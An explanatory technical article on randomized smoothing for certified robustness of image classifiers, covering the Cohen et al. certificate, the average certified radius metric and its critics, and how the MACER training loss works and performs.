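# Training smoothed classifiers to maximize certified radius, and the average certified radius as a metric

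## The smoothing certificate and the average certified radius

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, into a second classifier whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. Researchers developed it as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the network mislabel it. Networks with excellent accuracy on ordinary test images are typically easy to fool in this way. Many proposed defences withstood the attacks their inventors tried but failed against stronger ones, so some researchers turned to certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction.

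That size is the certified radius, and it depends heavily on how the network is trained. From 2020 on, several groups designed training methods to make it larger, and they mostly ranked these methods by the average certified radius (ACR). Researchers now disagree about whether ACR is a good way to rank them.

### The certificate

Two groups had already proved guarantees for smoothing when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the stronger one that most later work relies on. It starts from any base classifier f, which maps an input x to a label. Pick a noise level σ and add to every coordinate of x (for an image, every colour value of every pixel) an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often on such noisy copies:

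g(x) = the label c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has length about 28, while the certified radii stay below 2. Cohen and colleagues' intuition is that the large random perturbation drowns out the small malicious one.

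Now write p_A for the probability that the base classifier gives the correct label on a noisy copy of x, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up label. If the smoothed classifier is right at x, its prediction provably cannot change within the distance

R = σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.977 becomes about 2. Distance means l2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all coordinates. Cohen and colleagues note that an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

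Most papers use a simpler form. The runner-up can never have more than the probability left over, so p_B ≤ 1 − p_A, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the bound collapses to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The second form is never larger than the first and is sometimes smaller. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the first form gives 0.53 and the second gives 0.42. The two agree if a single runner-up takes all of the remaining 0.2, and Cohen and colleagues observed that the leftover probability tends to go to one label. The forms differ more sharply when no label has a majority. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.3, the first form still certifies a radius of 0.07, but the second certifies nothing for any input with p_A below 0.5, because Φ⁻¹ is negative there.

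The proof is short in the two-label case. For a perturbation δ, the smoothed prediction at x + δ depends on how f labels a cloud of noise centred at x + δ, but the only known fact about f is how it labels the cloud centred at x. The proof therefore considers the worst f consistent with that fact. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in hypothesis testing, this f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Shifting the cloud by δ towards the boundary lowers the correct label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

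The same construction shows that the bound is tight. For any perturbation longer than the certified radius, some base classifier with the same probabilities at x changes its smoothed prediction, so these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct a case where the smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

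### Certification by sampling

For a neural network nobody can compute these probabilities exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling, with a procedure they call CERTIFY:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of the input (they used 100), run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw N fresh noisy copies and count how many of them get the candidate label. N is the certification budget.
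3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on the candidate's probability, one that overshoots the true value with probability at most α. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for yes/no counts.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second draw has to be fresh because the label was chosen for its high count in the first sample, which would therefore tend to overestimate its probability. A wrong guess in the first step is mostly harmless, because the guessed label's true probability is then usually below one half, and the procedure abstains except with probability α. These steps estimate the probability of the top label, which equals p_A only when the smoothed classifier is right. They don't use the correct label, which is needed only afterwards to check the prediction.

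The usual settings are N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong through sampling error. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the confidence bound is about 0.989 and the radius is about 2.29σ. The radius would be 2.33σ if the true probability were known to be the observed 0.99. With this many samples, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card and 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with a thousand classes, where they certified only 500 images.

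The budget also puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose all N copies get the same label. A label with true probability p produces such a clean sweep with probability p^N, so the lowest p that the data cannot rule out at level α is the one with p^N = α, which gives p = α^(1/N). For the usual settings this is 0.99993, and

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/100,000)) ≈ 3.8σ

With N = 100,000 noisy copies, no input can get a certified radius above about 3.8σ. This holds even if the base classifier gives the same label everywhere, which makes its smoothed version robust at any distance. By the same formula, a million copies raise the ceiling only to about 4.35σ, and ten thousand lower it to about 3.2σ. At the common noise levels of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the ceiling for N = 100,000 is about 0.95, 1.9 and 3.8.

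### Certified accuracy, and why the base classifier needs noise

Papers usually summarize a smoothed classifier by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is plain accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors. The reported figures are approximations because a few certificates may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction and found that it made a negligible difference on ImageNet.

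Their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, show what the noise level does:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. The first row contains zeros because the sampling ceiling at σ = 0.25 is below 1.0. On a plot, the curve declines gradually and then drops abruptly to zero at the ceiling.

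These figures come from networks that Cohen and colleagues trained with noise. The certificate holds for any base classifier, but it is usually worthless for one trained only on clean images. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always moves an image far from where it started, so the distributions of noisy and natural images have almost no overlap. There is then no particular reason for a network trained only on clean images to label noisy ones correctly. Its p_A is therefore low, which gives a small radius or none.

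Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, measured how much certified accuracy falls when the network isn't trained with noise. They smoothed a standard CIFAR-10 network without retraining it and got certified accuracies of 7%, 3% and 0% at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, while a network of the same architecture trained with noise got 59%, 45% and 31%. At the smallest radius, the smoothed network's plain accuracy was 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 4% without noise in training and 52% with it. Putting a trained denoiser in front of the unchanged standard CIFAR-10 network raised its certified accuracy to 56%, 41% and 28%, so the original network could classify these images but had no way of coping with the noise.

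The common remedy is Gaussian training, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image and minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Cohen and colleagues justify it by starting from the natural aim of maximizing log p_A, summed over the training set. Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the correct label. Its estimate from samples is the fraction of copies labeled correctly, which has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot maximize it. They therefore replace each correct-or-incorrect outcome with the network's softmax probability for the correct label, which varies smoothly with the network's weights. The objective becomes the logarithm of this probability's average over the noise. By Jensen's inequality, it is at least the average of the logarithms, which is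 exactly minus the average cross-entropy on noisy copies. Lowering the Gaussian training loss therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation to log p_A.

That argument is a decent reason to expect good certificates, though it involves two approximations and doesn't include the radius. Cohen and colleagues suspected there was room for improvement, perhaps by training for certified accuracy at a chosen radius. They also found that the noise level in training should match the level used for smoothing, and that training with too little noise seemed to do more damage than training with too much.

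Papers in this area often compare against two later methods, SmoothAdv and Consistency. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which searches during training for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier and trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed inputs. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) introduced Consistency, which adds to the training loss a penalty on predictions that vary with the noise.

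### The average certified radius

Certified accuracy became awkward for comparing models once there were several training methods, because it is a curve over radii and the curves of two models often cross. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, which proposed a training loss built from the certified radius, pointed out that two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius. In their CIFAR-10 measurements at σ = 0.5, Gaussian training gave 65% certified accuracy at radius 0 and SmoothAdv gave 50%, but SmoothAdv led by 44% to 41% at radius 0.5 and by 29% to 9% at radius 1.5. Which model is better depends on the size of perturbation that matters, and benchmark papers usually don't focus on a particular size.

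So Zhai and colleagues also reported the average certified radius, the mean of the certified radii over the test set S, with misclassified inputs counted as zero:

ACR = (1/|S|) · Σ CR(x) · 1[g(x) = y]

Here CR(x) is the radius that CERTIFY returns for x, and the last factor is 1 if the smoothed prediction g(x) matches the correct label y and 0 otherwise. Abstentions also contribute zero. In the comparison above, SmoothAdv scores higher on this measure, 0.709 to 0.491.

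An invented test set of five inputs shows how the average relates to the curve. Take σ = 0.5 and ignore sampling error:

| Input | p_A | Smoothed prediction | Radius counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | wrong | 0 |
| 2 | 0.655 | correct | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.788 | correct | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.964 | correct | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9987 | correct | 1.5 |

Input 1 counts as zero because its predicted label is wrong. It may well have a certificate for that label, since a certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. The radii sum to 3.0, so the ACR is 3.0/5 = 0.6.

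Now trace the certified accuracy as r grows. Four of the five inputs count up to r = 0.2, which makes 80%. Between 0.2 and 0.4 it is 60%, between 0.4 and 0.9 it is 40%, between 0.9 and 1.5 it is 20%, and beyond that nothing. The area under this staircase is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.6

which is the ACR again. The match is no accident of the numbers. Each correctly classified input holds the curve up by one fifth from r = 0 as far as its own radius, so it contributes a strip of area one fifth times that radius, and adding up the strips is the same sum as taking the mean. As Zhai and colleagues note, the area under the accuracy-radius curve always equals the ACR.

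The identity implies that a model that is better at every radius must have the higher ACR, but the converse is false. A model that certified all five inputs at exactly 0.6 would also have an ACR of 0.6, with perfect accuracy up to that radius and none beyond it. Somebody worried about perturbations of size 0.5 would much prefer it to the model in the table.

The ceiling on single certificates also limits the average. With the usual settings, the ACR cannot exceed about 3.8σ times the model's plain accuracy. An ACR therefore means little without its noise level, so papers compare methods at a fixed σ.

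ACR became a common metric for smoothed classifiers. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) surveyed smoothing papers published at four leading machine-learning and AI conferences between 2020 and 2024, keeping those that proposed general-purpose methods and certified with the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. Ten of these papers customized the base classifier and claimed state-of-the-art results. Eight of the ten reported ACR, and seven based the claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues think this was a mistake because ACR rewards gains on easy inputs far more than gains on hard ones.

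## How MACER turns the certificate into a trainable loss

Zhai and colleagues designed MACER (short for "maximizing the certified radius") to train on the radius itself, which Gaussian training leaves out. Earlier groups had trained networks this way with certificates that bound a network's outputs by linear or convex approximations, but these were slow and could handle only shallow networks. The smoothing certificate depends only on the network's outputs on noisy inputs, so it works for a network of any size.

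CERTIFY computes the radius by counting labels, and a count has no useful gradient. The formula that converts the count into a radius also becomes extremely steep as p_A approaches 1, so a gradient through it can explode.

### From certified error to a hinge on the radius

Let ε be the size of perturbation that the classifier should withstand, and write η for the Gaussian noise. An input is a certified error at ε if its certified radius is below ε, with a radius of zero for a wrong prediction. That can happen in exactly two ways, so the error splits into two terms, each 0 or 1:

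1[CR(x) < ε] = 1[g(x) ≠ y] + 1[g(x) = y and CR(x) < ε]

The first term is an ordinary misclassification. The second is a correct prediction that isn't robust enough. Gradient descent can minimize neither directly, so Zhai and colleagues looked for a surrogate loss for each, and set three conditions:

- The surrogate must never be smaller than the error it replaces, so that a low loss guarantees a low error.
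- It must be differentiable with respect to the network's weights.
- Its value and its gradient must be numerically stable.

MACER uses cross-entropy as the loss for misclassification. Strictly, this misses the first condition by a constant factor, because a misclassified input can give its correct label a probability just under one half, where the loss is about 0.69 (with the natural logarithm) and the error is 1. Dividing the loss by 0.69 fixes the bound and changes only the relative weight of the two terms, so the shortfall matters little.

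For the second term they chose a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line until a quantity reaches its target and is zero from there on:

λ · max(ε + ε̃ − CR(x), 0) · 1[g(x) = y]

The target is ε plus a safety margin ε̃ > 0, and λ must be at least 1/ε̃. These choices satisfy the first condition. When a correctly classified input has a radius below ε, the error is 1. The radius is more than ε̃ below the target, so multiplying the gap by λ gives a loss above 1. In every other case the error is 0, and the hinge cannot be negative.

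The last factor restricts the hinge to correctly classified inputs, because the first term of the decomposition already penalizes misclassified ones. The radius term therefore never helps to correct a wrong prediction, so the classifier must learn to do that from cross-entropy alone.

### Soft smoothing

The hinge is differentiable only if the radius is. The true p_A changes smoothly with the weights, but its estimate from noisy copies has zero gradient, a problem Gaussian training also had to get around. If 12 of 16 copies get the correct label, a tiny change to the weights almost always leaves 12 correct.

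Gradients can be estimated from hard labels. For SmoothAdv, Salman and colleagues derived an unbiased estimate of how the smoothed probabilities change with the input, using only the base classifier's outputs and not its derivatives. Attacks that used this estimate were weak, and Salman and colleagues suspected that it was too noisy.

Zhai and colleagues used soft smoothing instead, which averages softmax probabilities over the noise. Write u_c(x) for the network's logit for label c, the raw score that goes into the softmax. The softmax with inverse temperature β is

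z_c(x; β) = exp(β · u_c(x)) / Σ exp(β · u_c′(x)), summed over all labels c′

Let z̄_c(x) be the average of z_c(x + η; β) over the noise. The soft smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest average. If that is the correct label y, and z̄_B is the largest average among the other labels, its certified radius is

R_soft = σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(z̄_y) − Φ⁻¹(z̄_B)]

This is the two-label form of the usual certificate, with averaged softmax probabilities in place of label frequencies. The softmax probabilities for each noisy copy vary smoothly with the weights, so even an average over a few copies has a gradient.

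R_soft is a proven radius for the soft smoothed classifier. The proof uses a lemma by Salman and colleagues. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over Gaussian noise centred at x. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, so moving x by a distance d changes this value by at most d/σ.

The lemma comes from the same worst case as the original certificate. Suppose ĥ(x) = p. Among all functions h with this average, ĥ changes fastest as x moves in a given direction when h is 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction and 0 on the other. In that case, ĥ(x) changes at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) changes at a rate of 1/σ.

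The lemma applies to each label's softmax output. A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹(z̄_y) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the same quantity for any rival label by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so the correct label still has the highest smoothed score as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ/2 times the original gap, which is R_soft. Cohen and colleagues point out that the same lemma proves their own theorem for hard smoothing if h is 1 when the base classifier returns a given label and 0 otherwise.

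The conversion by Φ⁻¹ makes large radii possible. The plain average ĥ is also Lipschitz, with constant √(2/π)/σ, but a radius derived from this constant alone cannot exceed about 0.63σ, even if ĥ assigns probability 1 to one class.

The inverse temperature β controls how closely soft smoothing approximates a vote. Suppose there are only two classes, and the correct label's logit is 0.2 higher than the other's on some noisy copy. The correct label's softmax probability is 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 16. As β goes to infinity, every copy counts as 0 or 1 and the soft radius converges to the hard one.

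A larger β therefore gives a better approximation but makes optimization harder. When β is large, a copy far from the decision boundary has a softmax output of almost exactly 0 or 1 and almost no gradient, while a copy close to the boundary has a very large gradient. Salman and colleagues had used the same sharpened softmax to derive their attack and warned that the problem becomes increasingly ill-behaved as β grows. Zhai and colleagues found that training stayed stable if they applied the large β only to the hinge.

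### The algorithm, step by step

In the hinge, ε and ε̃ appear only as a sum. Zhai and colleagues replaced them with a single setting, γ = 2(ε + ε̃)/σ, so the target radius is γσ/2. The other settings are the noise level σ, the number k of noisy copies per input, the weight λ of the hinge, and β. Their Algorithm 1 repeats these steps:

1. Take a minibatch of n labeled training inputs.
2. Draw k noisy copies of each input at noise level σ.
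3. Run the network on all the copies and average the softmax outputs over the k copies of each input. Call the averages ẑ.
4. Collect the inputs whose correct label has the highest average. Call this set G.
5. For each input in G, find the runner-up label.
6. For each input in G, compute the gap ξ = Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_B), where B is the runner-up. The estimated soft radius is σ/2 times this gap.
7. Change the weights by one step of any gradient-based optimizer to reduce

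−(1/n) · Σ log ẑ_y + (λσ/2n) · Σ max(γ − ξ, 0)

The first sum runs over the whole minibatch and the second only over G. The first sum averages the softmax outputs before taking the logarithm, whereas Gaussian training takes the logarithm for each copy. Gaussian training is the special case of MACER with k = 1 and λ = 0.

On CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues used k = 16, γ = 8 and β = 16, with λ = 12 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 4 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1.0 they trained without the hinge at first and set λ to 12 after lowering the learning rate. On ImageNet they used two copies per input, with λ = 6 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 3 at the two higher noise levels.

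Like TRADES, an earlier loss for adversarial training, MACER's loss adds a robustness term to a classification term and uses λ to balance accuracy and robustness. MACER omits the search for an adversarial example that TRADES runs on every input, which takes several extra passes through the network.

An invented input with three possible labels shows how the pieces combine. Label 1 is correct, σ = 0.5, λ = 4, γ = 8, and β is 16 in the hinge and 1 in the cross-entropy. To keep the table small, there are only four noisy copies:

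| Copy | Logits of labels 1, 2, 3 | Softmax of label 1, β = 1 | Softmax of labels 1, 2, 3, β = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.736 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 |
| 2 | 1.5, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.547 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 |
| 3 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.832, 0.168, 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.039, 0.000, 0.961 |
| Average | | 0.519 | 0.718, 0.042, 0.240 |

The cross-entropy term is −log 0.519 = 0.66. Label 1 has the highest average, so the input belongs to G, and the runner-up is label 3. The gap is Φ⁻¹(0.718) − Φ⁻¹(0.240) ≈ 1.28, which makes the soft radius 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. This is 1.68 short of the target radius, γσ/2 = 2.0, and multiplying the shortfall by λ = 4 gives a hinge of 6.7. The total loss is about 7.4, nearly all of it from the hinge.

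If label 3 were the correct one instead, the prediction would be wrong, the hinge would not apply, and the loss would be just the cross-entropy, about 1.5. This is much lower than the loss for a correct prediction with a small radius. In general, when an input goes from misclassified to correctly classified, its loss gains a penalty of almost λγσ/2, which is 8 at these settings. The jump doesn't affect the gradient, because each step treats the set G as fixed, so training doesn't keep inputs misclassified to avoid the penalty. But the value of the loss is a poor guide to progress, because it can rise when the network starts to classify more inputs correctly.

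### What the target of 4σ does

The derivation started from certified error at one perturbation size ε, but the final algorithm does not use ε. With γ = 8, the target radius is 4σ at every noise level. For σ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the condition λ ≥ 1/ε̃ holds for any margin ε̃ of at least 0.25, so the same hinge is a valid surrogate for every ε up to 1.75.

If only two labels have any probability, then z̄_B = 1 − z̄_y, and the soft radius reduces to σ · Φ⁻¹(z̄_y). It reaches 4σ when z̄_y is about 0.99997. A radius of 4σ is just above the maximum of about 3.8σ that can be certified with 100,000 copies. So if training could measure the averages exactly, the hinge would hardly ever switch off for an input whose certified radius could still grow. With more labels, it can switch off slightly sooner. For example, if nine rivals share the leftover probability equally, the gap reaches 8 when Φ⁻¹(z̄_y)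 is about 3.74.

When the radius is below the hinge's target, the hinge is linear in the radius, so its gradient is −λ times the gradient of the radius. Misclassified inputs contribute nothing, so the average over a minibatch is −λ times the gradient of the mean soft radius with errors counted as zero, which is the ACR of the soft smoothed classifier on that minibatch. MACER as Zhai and colleagues ran it is therefore close to gradient ascent on a soft version of ACR, with cross-entropy added. It would be surprising if it did badly on ACR, and any bias in how ACR weights inputs is also in the training signal.

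### How steep the radius is

In the one-sided form, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), or equivalently Φ(R/σ) = p_A. Differentiating both sides with respect to p_A gives φ(R/σ) · (1/σ) · dR/dp_A = 1, and therefore

dR/dp_A = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))

The density φ is largest at zero and falls off very quickly on either side, so the slope is smallest at p_A = 0.5 and grows without limit towards 1:

| p_A | Radius | Slope of the radius in p_A |
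|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 37.5σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ |

Raising p_A from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.025σ to the radius, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.27σ, about eleven times as much. Sun and colleagues base much of their case against ACR on this difference. Zhai and colleagues treated it as a numerical problem, because gradient ascent on the radius alone would produce very large gradients on the inputs the network already classified best.

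The hinge solves this because it is zero for any input whose gap exceeds the target γ. Only inputs with a gap between 0 and γ contribute a gradient, and Zhai and colleagues prove that the slope is bounded on this range. The slope can still be large. The runner-up's average is at most 1 − z̄_y, so the gap is at least 2Φ⁻¹(z̄_y), and while the hinge is active Φ⁻¹(z̄_y) must be below γ/2 = 4. In the two-label case the slope can therefore get as high as σ/φ(4), which is about 7,500σ, or some 3,000 times the slope at one half.

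Training doesn't adjust probabilities directly, though. It changes weights, which change logits, and the softmax flattens out near 1 just where Φ⁻¹ becomes steep. The following calculation, which is not from Zhai and colleagues' paper, shows how far the two effects cancel. It is idealized. Assume that there are only two labels, that the network is equally confident on every noisy copy, and that one softmax serves both terms of the loss. Let m be the correct label's lead in logits, so that its average probability p is 1/(1 + exp(−βm)). One more unit of m raises p by β · p(1 − p), and hence

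- the cross-entropy falls by β · (1 − p)
- the radius grows by σβ · p(1 − p)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

Leaving out the factors β and σβ, the two slopes are:

| p | Cross-entropy | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 0.9987 | 0.0013 | 0.30 |

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining error, so Gaussian training has almost no effect on an input once the network is confident about it. The radius gradient falls only by half between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9987, and near p = 1 it shrinks very slowly, like 1/Φ⁻¹(p). With λ = 4 and σ = 0.5, the hinge gradient is 2.5 times as large as the cross-entropy gradient at p = 0.5 and about 450 times as large at p = 0.9987. For a misclassified input, the hinge gradient is zero. MACER therefore puts more weight than Gaussian training on inputs that the network already classifies correctly, without an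 exploding gradient.

Equal confidence on every copy is the least realistic assumption here, and relaxing it changes the result somewhat. At β = 16, a copy on which the correct label leads by 0.65 logits has a softmax probability of 0.99997. If all sixteen copies have at least this lead, the estimated gap exceeds 8 and the hinge is off for that step, whatever the true p_A is. All sixteen copies are classified correctly 85% of the time for an input with p_A = 0.99, and 19% of the time for one with p_A = 0.9. The hinge can therefore be off on many steps for easy inputs.

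When the hinge is active on such an input, it acts through the copies near the decision boundary. Suppose the network is certain and right about fifteen copies and undecided about the sixteenth. Increasing the correct class's lead on that copy would raise the radius at a rate of 3.6σ per logit. The rate for an undecided copy is only 0.63σ if the input's average is near one half. So the conclusion of the idealized calculation still holds in a different form, because the hinge's gradient on a borderline copy is nearly six times as large for an easy input as for one that the network barely gets right.

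### Soft radius in training, hard bound in certification

Zhai and colleagues train with soft smoothing but certify with the hard smoothing of Cohen and colleagues. The final certificates are valid regardless, since the theorem holds for any base classifier. But the radius that MACER maximizes is a different quantity from the radius that its evaluation reports:

| | Training | Certification |
|---|---|---|
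| What it averages | softmax probabilities at β = 16 | predicted labels |
| Compares the top label with | the runner-up | all other labels together |
| Noisy copies per input | 16, or 2 on ImageNet | usually 100,000 |
| Allowance for sampling error | none | lower confidence bound at α = 0.001 |

The difference in the second row matters most for inputs without a majority label. During training, these inputs have a small positive radius, and the model is adjusted to enlarge it, while certification almost always abstains on them. In the three-label example, where the correct label has a majority, the soft radius was 0.32, and the one-sided formula gives 0.29 for the same averages.

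Certifying with the two-label form would remove this mismatch, but the one-sided form needs only one bound. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, explain that the two-label form requires bounds on several label probabilities at once, all estimated from the same samples. The safe way to keep the total risk at α is to allow each of c labels a risk of only α/c, which loosens every bound, especially with the thousand classes of ImageNet. They propose pooling the unlikely labels into groups so that there are fewer bounds to compute.

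Soft and hard smoothing can also predict different labels. Suppose that on 60% of noisy copies the network gives the correct label a softmax probability of 0.51 against 0.49 at β = 1, and that on the other 40% it gives the correct label 0.05. Under hard smoothing, the correct label wins the vote with p_A = 0.6, for a radius of about 0.25σ. Under soft smoothing, its average probability is 0.33 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 16, so MACER would treat the input as misclassified and leave it out of the hinge. A larger β makes such cases rarer, which is one reason to prefer it.

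Zhai and colleagues also give a procedure for certifying the soft smoothed classifier, but it relies on looser confidence bounds. Counts of right and wrong labels allow the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, while softmax outputs can take any value between 0 and 1 and need a more general inequality, such as Hoeffding's or the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance. Even if all 100,000 copies had a softmax probability of exactly 1, the Hoeffding bound would certify at most about 2.5σ and the empirical Bernstein bound about 3.6σ, against 3.8σ for counted labels. When Zhai and colleagues certified nine CIFAR-10 models both ways, using the empirical Bernstein bound for the soft version, hard smoothing consistently gave larger radii. A gap remained even as β went to infinity, where the two classifiers coincide and only the confidence bounds differ.

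## What MACER gains and which part produces the gain

Zhai and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer network (ResNet-110), and on ImageNet, with a 50-layer one (ResNet-50). They trained one network for each noise level, σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and smoothed it with the same noise. For comparison they used networks that other groups had released. The Gaussian-trained ones came from Cohen and colleagues. For SmoothAdv they had hundreds of released variants to choose from, and at each noise level they took the one with the highest ACR. The results were:

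| Dataset | σ | Gaussian training | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.416 | 0.538 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.709 | 0.726 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.458 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.528 | 0.544 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.863 | 1.003 | 1.008 |

MACER has the highest ACR in every row. It beats Gaussian training by a third to almost three quarters on CIFAR-10 and by about 16% on ImageNet. It beats SmoothAdv by at most about 3%.

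The certified accuracy curves of MACER and SmoothAdv cross. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, MACER certifies more images at radius 0 (81% against 74%) and is still slightly ahead at 0.5, but at 0.75 SmoothAdv certifies 47% and MACER 43%. The gaps are wider at σ = 0.5, where MACER leads by 16 points at radius 0 but SmoothAdv certifies 23% of the images at 1.75 and MACER 12%. The ImageNet curves cross in the same way at the two higher noise levels. Zhai and colleagues acknowledged that the order depends on the radius, yet they claimed in their abstract, based on ACR, that MACER performs better than every earlier provable l2 defence.

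MACER's large advantage at small radii in the original comparison came mostly from the choice of SmoothAdv variant, which Zhai and colleagues selected by ACR. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) introduced a later training method, CAT-RS, and retested the earlier ones. At σ = 0.5, it used a SmoothAdv variant trained against perturbations of size 1.0, whereas Zhai and colleagues had used one trained against size 2.0. The size-1.0 variant had a plain accuracy of 65%, compared with 50% for the size-2.0 variant, and an ACR of 0.684. In these tests, its curve stayed within two percentage points of MACER's at every listed radius.

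### Noisy copies and the radius term

MACER's gain over Gaussian training could come from the extra noisy copies or from the hinge on the radius. Zhai and colleagues varied the number of copies k and the hinge's weight λ in separate experiments on CIFAR-10. Put together, their ACRs show what each change does alone:

| σ | 1 copy, λ = 0 (Gaussian training) | 16 copies, λ = 0 | 1 copy, λ = 12 | 16 copies, λ = 12 |
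|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.416 | 0.488 | 0.448 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.306 | 0.712 |

At σ = 0.25, about half of the total gain of 0.140 comes without any radius term. The hinge adds the other half, but only if training uses enough noisy copies of each input. With one copy, the "average" softmax output is a single value, which is a poor estimate of the probability over all the noise. At σ = 0.5, training the hinge on one copy was harmful and left a plain accuracy of 36%.

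The Gaussian column is an imperfect control because those networks trained for 150 epochs (passes over the training set), while Zhai and colleagues trained their main CIFAR-10 models for 440, with a lower initial learning rate. The 0.491 also looks too low. A network's ACR should equal the area under its certified accuracies, and the accuracies listed for this network give about 0.52. Jeong and colleagues reported 0.525 for Gaussian training at this noise level. If 0.525 is correct, the extra copies contributed nothing at σ = 0.5 and the radius term produced the whole gain.

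Sun and colleagues ran the missing control, though for another purpose. They gave Gaussian training four noisy copies of each input instead of one, to match the usual setting of the later methods, and kept to 150 epochs. At σ = 0.25 its ACR was 0.486, practically the same as the 0.488 that MACER reaches without the hinge, and the two certified accuracy curves agree to within about a point. The extra copies are therefore enough to explain that part of the gain, without the longer schedule or MACER's averaging before the logarithm. At σ = 0.5 and 1.0, four copies gave 0.562 and 0.534, compared with 0.525 and 0.511 for the single-copy networks that Jeong and colleagues measured. Extra copies do help at those noise levels, but much less than the radius term does.

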